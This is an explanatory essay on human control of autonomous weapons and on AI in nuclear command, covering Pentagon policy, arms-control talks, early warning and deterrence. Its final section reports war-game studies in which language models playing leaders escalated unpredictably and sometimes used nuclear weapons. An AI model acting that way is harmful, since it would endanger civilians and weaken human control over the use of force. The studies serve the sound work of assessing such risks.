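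The loss of control over whole campaigns is still a prediction, but Petraeus and Flanagan, who want the American military to automate faster, describe a similar danger. In their scenario, one side's autonomous weapons attack, the other side's autonomous defenses respond, and within minutes both sides are in an exchange that no commander intended.

### Three tests of human control

The Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since 1980, can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that an operator normally controls it directly and switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. The operator can still stop the gun but can't check every shot, so human control lies mostly in the decision to switch modes. This works well because a fast object diving at a warship is almost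 always a weapon.

Just Security reports that in Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens, and a drone that lost its signal could continue by computer vision. Nobody could call it back after that. At 60 miles an hour, a drone covers its last 500 yards in about 17 seconds, which leaves little time for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk into view. Five miles would take it five minutes, giving the scene more time to change after the pilot's decision.

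The same problem arises with groups of targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a drone swarm is sent against a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the software chose them.

A commander who approves targets from an AI-ranked list is in the loop in the strictest sense, but may have the least real control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is one attack every 86 seconds on average, although many people presumably shared the approvals. Milley and Schmidt cite a *+972 Magazine* investigation into Lavender, an Israeli program that identified suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation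 found that people spent about 20 seconds authorizing each strike.

Early in the war with Iran, American forces also struck a girls' school by mistake. Their data labeled it a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. NOTUS doesn't say that AI proposed the target. But an officer who sees only the same wrong label could easily approve the strike. Human approval therefore protects civilians only if the officer has time and an independent way to check the target.

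Specialists increasingly worry about this sort of case. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview, Horowitz is more concerned about generals who trust their dashboards too much than about killer drones. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* places the lethal decision in the software that assigns targets, regardless of what is sent to strike them. If that is right, a rule that covers only the drone will miss much of the problem.

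### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy and replaced the version Scharre helped draft in 2012. Designers must ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Testers must show that the weapons work as intended. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Non-lethal systems and those that defend ships and bases are exempt from these reviews.

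Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, stresses that it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or restrict research or prototypes. It also doesn't require a human in the loop, a phrase the drafters left out on purpose. Horowitz gives the example of a future missile fired where radio links don't work. After a commander authorizes force and a pilot decides to launch, the missile uses its own computer vision to look for an enemy aircraft, and nobody can recall it. In Horowitz's view, the commander's and the pilot's decisions supply the human judgment.

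In a harder example, a commander sends an uncrewed jet to hunt enemy bombers and the jet decides when to fire. The commander's judgment now covers a whole mission. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" judgment, so it is unclear how long a mission can last, or how large an area it can cover, before the judgment no longer qualifies. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. That is a fair reason to avoid one rule for every weapon, but the vagueness leaves outsiders with no way to tell when the Pentagon has broken its own rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

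Horowitz spent much of his 2025 article explaining that the directive does not require a human in the loop. The confusion persists inside the Pentagon, where a defense official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop."

By then the directive was part of a public dispute. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026) recounts in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March. Petraeus and Flanagan's March essay doesn't mention the dispute, although the dispute concerned who may set limits on the kind of weapon they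 were recommending.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable," which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A strict reading would exclude Horowitz's missile, since nobody can correct it after launch.

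Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later to warn against a hurried revision that cut back testing or human judgment. The deadline was September 3. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to come. The requirements above come from the 2023 text, and a later version may differ.

Congress may also define the standard. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Liang reports that the bill would also require a way for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a register of failures and near misses. These requirements are much more concrete than the directive's, but operators need a working communications link to supervise or stop a weapon, and armies most want autonomy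 where they have no such link. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

### Scharre's five measures

Scharre first proposes a minimum standard for human involvement. The person who authorizes an attack should know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful, and every use of an autonomous weapon should have limits on area, time and type of target. This standard improves on the Pentagon's wording because it specifies what the person must know. A Phalanx operator could meet it, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name from a list probably could not.

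Three other measures are meant to prevent accidents and escalation. The United States would share its methods for testing military AI with other countries. It would also join Britain in seeking an agreement among nuclear powers on human control of nuclear weapons. Governments would also agree on rules for autonomous drones at sea and in the air, modeled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019, people decided how to respond, but an autonomous drone might follow an instruction to fire back. Such rules would serve rivals' shared interest in avoiding accidental clashes, though each side will want to keep its drones' instructions secret.

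The most contentious measure is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Many fighters don't wear uniforms, and Scharre doubts that software could reliably tell a combatant with a rifle from a farmer guarding a field, or a real surrender from a feigned one. Horowitz agrees that it is easier to show that a weapon can recognize ships and aircraft than to show that it can recognize individual people.

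The best objection comes from Scharre's own reasoning. He dismisses a total ban because autonomous weapons are too useful for armies to give up, but weapons that hunt people may be among the most useful. If jamming makes autonomy valuable in Ukraine, much of that value lies in attacking people, because Russia now relies on small teams of infantry there.

Scharre could answer that armies would give up less under the ban than this implies. A pilot could still pick out a soldier and let terminal guidance finish the attack, so armies would lose only the weapons that search for people unaided. It is harder to argue that the ban could be enforced. A software change that no inspector could see from outside could switch a drone from searching for trucks to searching for people. A ban would therefore depend heavily on restraint, and on investigators who can work out after an attack what the drone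 had been searching for.

### The case for adoption

Milley and Schmidt expect increasingly autonomous weapons to dominate future wars and want the United States to lead in building them. They argue that robots could save civilian lives in city fighting, while admitting that the death tolls in Gaza and Ukraine cast doubt on the idea that war is becoming less deadly. They would require military AI to be able to distinguish civilian from military targets and to stay "under human command," and they would have the Pentagon test it continuously. They would also use economic restrictions to limit access to military AI for countries that refuse similar rules.

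"Human command" is as ambiguous as "in the loop." Milley and Schmidt criticize Lavender for its lack of oversight, so they presumably want oversight to be more than a formality, but they don't set a minimum standard for it. They are more specific about procurement, advising the Pentagon to support dozens of drone startups, and they disclose Schmidt's stake in the industry. Kelly (2024) discussed the essay on NPR in *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future*.

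Petraeus and Flanagan write more bluntly that the side that waits for human approval before acting "will lose." Yet they describe the controls they would keep in more detail than Milley and Schmidt do. Before a mission, commanders would program its boundaries, time limit, permitted targets, prohibited actions and conditions for aborting. People could redirect the machines or call them off while communications last. People would also decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose.

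Those limits on area, time and targets are nearly the same as Scharre's. The disagreement is mostly about whether autonomous weapons should target people and how urgently armies should automate. Petraeus and Flanagan give the example of a weapon that could attack armored vehicles in a set corridor but would need human confirmation within 500 meters of a school or hospital. If the enemy has jammed the communications link, nobody can confirm an attack. The rule then protects the school or hospital only if the weapon holds its fire by default, and a commander losing a battle would be tempted to change that default.

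They also complained that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and no new force to use them. In September 2026, six months after the essay, Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 1, 2027, for its first operations. The Senate committee had already proposed a similar command in June, with responsibility for doctrine, so the essay was one of several possible influences. The mission statement in the memo Vincent obtained emphasizes cheap production and "winning the cost exchange," and does not specify what commanders may delegate to a machine.

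### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since a 2014 meeting in Geneva. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November 2026 review conference. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument," without settling its content or legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States.

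Most of the pressure for a treaty comes from other countries. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the conference. In early 2024, Scharre had counted about 30 governments in favor of a ban. The two numbers measure different things, because a binding instrument could regulate the weapons without banning them, as Scharre proposed.

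Washington's alternative has been a political declaration on responsible military AI, which more than 50 governments had joined by February 2024. Horowitz regards it as a useful model for countries writing their own policies. Scharre supports its principles but points out that it doesn't restrict weapons that target people.

Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus. One of its committees voted in November 2023 to ask the secretary-general for a report on the subject. Scharre thinks a ban would be meaningless without the major military powers. Yet he also lists cluster munitions among the weapons that governments have banned with relative success, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shame some buyers and deter some manufacturers, but it would not bind Russia,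 which has the V2U.

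## AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. The American version has more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites that detect the flare of a missile launch. AI could give the launch order or mislead the person who gives it. An enemy could also use AI to find and destroy a country's nuclear weapons before anyone orders their use. Most government promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the launch order, probably because those promises are the easiest to make.

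### Who orders a launch

The Soviet Union came close to automating retaliation with Perimeter, a system that Westerners call the Dead Hand. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the political scientist Sam Winter-Levy described it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the country's leadership was gone. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described it as only semi-automatic. Leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and tested its links to the General Staff. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few junior officers in a deep bunker. These officers, who would have known almost nothing about what had happened, then decided whether to send up rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

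Perimeter had the sensible purpose of giving leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, by assuring them that retaliation would follow even a successful attack on the capital. An article in War on the Rocks also cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that automatic retaliation gives an enemy less reason to test its opponent's resolve. This effect depends on the enemy knowing about the system, and Moscow kept Perimeter secret. The article also mentions media reports that Perimeter now uses AI, but these are thin evidence.

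Britain handles the same problem without sensors. Each of its missile submarines carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. That August it joined the United States and France in a broader commitment to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader. But Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that the three governments' paper doesn't mention AI. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's main AI office, also notes that an early draft of the US declaration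 on responsible military AI included similar nuclear language, but the final version did not.

President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Their statement is nonbinding and narrower than the 2022 commitment because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

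Two Foreign Affairs essays came before the Lima statement, but there is no public evidence that either led to it. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged Biden and Xi to begin talks on the dangers of AI, drawing on how Washington and Moscow had learned to limit nuclear arms. Four months later Scharre proposed an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. By then the idea was already American policy. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces it to a January 2021 report by a US national commission on AI. In the spring of 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match the American, British and French promise of human control, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control their nuclear weapons*. Kissinger had met Xi in July 2023 and may have raised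 the subject privately, but that would be evidence that his visit, rather than his essay, had influence.

Russia has since made a similar commitment. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, it said that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. *Messages from Moscow* says its author knew of no earlier Russian statement like it. The wording would probably permit Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because the officers in the bunker make the final choice. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from North Korea or Israel.

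These governments have not agreed on what the promise requires. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) complains that there are no shared definitions and no way to hold anyone to account. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have yet to formally renounce letting AI make launch decisions.

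President Donald Trump and Xi continued the discussion at a September 2026 summit that produced a plan for an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covers more than nuclear weapons but leaves "major" and "involved" undefined. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

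### What the person in command believes

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would start with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

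Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, fears in the Foreign Affairs essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that AI could put American officials in Petrov's position. An intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour and cannot be recalled. American and Russian forces are both ready to "launch on warning," meaning as soon as they detect incoming missiles, so a leader would have only minutes to judge whether the attack is real. An American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, but may also wait until an enemy warhead lands.

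Engineers would have to train an AI system to warn of a nuclear missile attack without data from a real one, because the only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, used bombs dropped from aircraft. Dumbacher expects they would use data from missile tests and space tracking, along with synthetic data. Such a system might report an attack that isn't happening, and officials might not be able to see why. Dumbacher cites research showing that people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to it.

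That deference could be dangerous even if the system were very accurate. Suppose it detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while the chance of a real attack on any day is one in ten thousand. It would raise about ten false alarms for every real one, so an officer who trusted the alarms of this "99.9 percent accurate" system would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and a system trained on synthetic data might not have a reliable false-alarm rate either.

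Ordinary automation produced the false alarm in the Petrov case, and better software might have recognized the sunlight, so the case doesn't show that AI would make warning less reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. The lack of attack data matters less for some tasks than for others. Test launches provide data on real launches, and satellites have decades of data on sunlight and clouds, but nobody has data on a large attack or on how an enemy would disguise one. Petrov's best reason for doubt was his idea of how a war would start, which was not in the satellite data.

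Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command, except for cybersecurity, administrative work and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. Human operators would still report incoming missiles, and confirming a launch from satellite or radar data would stay only partly automated. Intelligence agencies would label AI-generated material. Dumbacher also suggests requiring a president to consult congressional leaders before a first strike, or setting aside time to check the intelligence behind one. The United States can accept the delay because enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Dumbacher mistakenly writes that the Pentagon requires "meaningful human control" of autonomous drones, a stricter standard than the one in Directive 3000.09.

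Even with a ban on AI in the warning system, AI errors could still reach a president by other routes. Shanahan worries more about conventional sensors, intelligence software and chatbots outside the nuclear system, because their errors could enter an ordinary briefing without anyone realizing that AI was involved. Dumbacher's labels would help, provided analysts keep them when summarizing one another's reports.

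Deepfakes, the subject of Dumbacher's title, seem more dangerous in the days before a missile launch than during the missile's half-hour flight. A fake video cannot make missiles appear on radar, but it could persuade a leader that a Chinese exercise was the start of an invasion, and a leader who already expected war would be quicker to believe a false warning. The 2022 deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons failed within hours, partly because Zelensky himself could rebut it. In a crisis, a leader might not get such a quick rebuttal from an adversary.

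*The Fog of AI* (2026), published in Foreign Affairs a week after Dumbacher's essay, discusses deterrence more broadly. Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that a country is able and willing to inflict unacceptable harm. Militaries already use AI to analyze satellite images and assess an enemy's strength, and the essay warns that AI's influence on decisions could undermine deterrence. A threat that would convince a human analyst may fail if a rival's software misreads it, and the country making the threat may not know how that software works.

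How much officials trust AI will also change over time. In an article on AI and nuclear systems, Horowitz (2026) argues that new technologies often go through an early period of hype, when people think they work better than they do. If so, the risk that officials will defer too much to an AI system may be greatest soon after their military adopts it, before they have seen it fail.

### Whether the weapons would survive

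A country deters a nuclear attack if it can answer with a devastating strike of its own, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) conclude that AI probably could not take that ability away, because an attacker would have to solve several hard problems at once.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for quiet boats across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine as a decoy. Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles, are easier to find. AI could search satellite images and intercepted signals far faster than analysts can, shrinking the area an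 attacker would have to bomb. Defenders can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, deploying fake trucks, sending fewer radio signals and driving faster.

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not reach them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to help block the order, but an attacker could not test one on the real network without risking discovery. Missile defense would then have to stop whatever the enemy still launched. AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and rivals can disguise their missile tests to mislead the software.

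Even a strike that destroyed 95 percent of a country's 300 warheads would leave 15, enough to destroy several large cities. The chance of destroying all 300 is much lower than 95 percent, because the attacker must succeed against every one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 300 | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | about 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
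| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

The last column treats each warhead separately, but warheads come in groups. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200, so missing a single submarine could leave far more than 15 warheads.

Whether 15 warheads are enough to deter an attack is partly a political question. Many academics think they are, because no prize is worth losing several cities. American planners have long pursued "damage limitation" because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. An attacker who thought that way might be tempted by a strike that would destroy 95 percent of an enemy's warheads, especially if missile defenses could stop most of the rest. If the defenses stopped 80 percent of the remaining 15, three would get through.

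In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Pimpale argues that such a strike has been too expensive, but that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral restraint on leaders.

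The cost estimate is the weak point of the argument. Pimpale's example starts with a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile, a cost-exchange ratio of 10. Making the interceptor ten times cheaper would only bring the ratio to 1, and reaching the example's $100,000 interceptor would take a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale's evidence supports a much smaller saving. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examined, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Larger savings would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale gives examples of these, such as a $100,000 satellite sensor with parts worth a few thousand. The argument doesn't depend entirely on the hundredfold figure, because a much richer country could win a race even if interceptors cost as much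 as missiles.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani had already considered very fast AI progress on the podcast. They think the important question is whether AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors going up and have time to respond, which counts against Pimpale's plan. But they might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analyzing intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open dangerous "windows" in which a country's weapons were exposed without it knowing. Militaries would still need time to test and absorb the technology, and a president would have to risk the country on a plan nobody had fully rehearsed.

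The two accept that fully automated AI research could change their conclusion. That possibility has become harder to dismiss since their essay appeared. According to Kimball, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating such research. But faster AI would also help defenders. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception.

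Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous long before any country can carry one out. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that worried governments may build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or cut the number of steps before a counterattack. Each measure makes the weapons harder to destroy but an accidental launch more likely. A government could also keep its promise of human control while leaving an officer in Petrov's position less time to judge whether a warning is real.

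### Language models in war games

Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider, both then at Stanford, warned against relying on language models for high-stakes military decisions in an April 2024 Foreign Affairs essay, *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*. They had helped run an experiment, led by Juan-Pablo Rivera, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base (an untuned version of GPT-4), Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat played national leaders. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The simulations started from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

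All five models, which are now obsolete, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the most violent, but it had not had the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its results are weak evidence about the products a military would buy.

Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues also compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. This comparison is more informative than the first experiment, which had no human players and so could not show how much the game itself encouraged escalation.

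Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which is meant for the battlefield. Full-scale attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare, but no model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

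These results are a good reason not to give a language model launch authority, and the effect of the deadline is worrying because real nuclear decisions also have deadlines. But the percentages don't predict how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, because both Payne and Rivera's team gave the models a power that no government is known to have given them, in simulations with no real casualties. A model may also treat such a prompt as a story that calls for a dramatic ending.

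Commanders are more likely to get advice from a model than to hand it control, and games between models cannot show how people would respond to that advice. A better test would give one group of officers an AI adviser and another group the same raw data, then present both groups with a false alarm like Petrov's and count how many officers in each recommend a launch.
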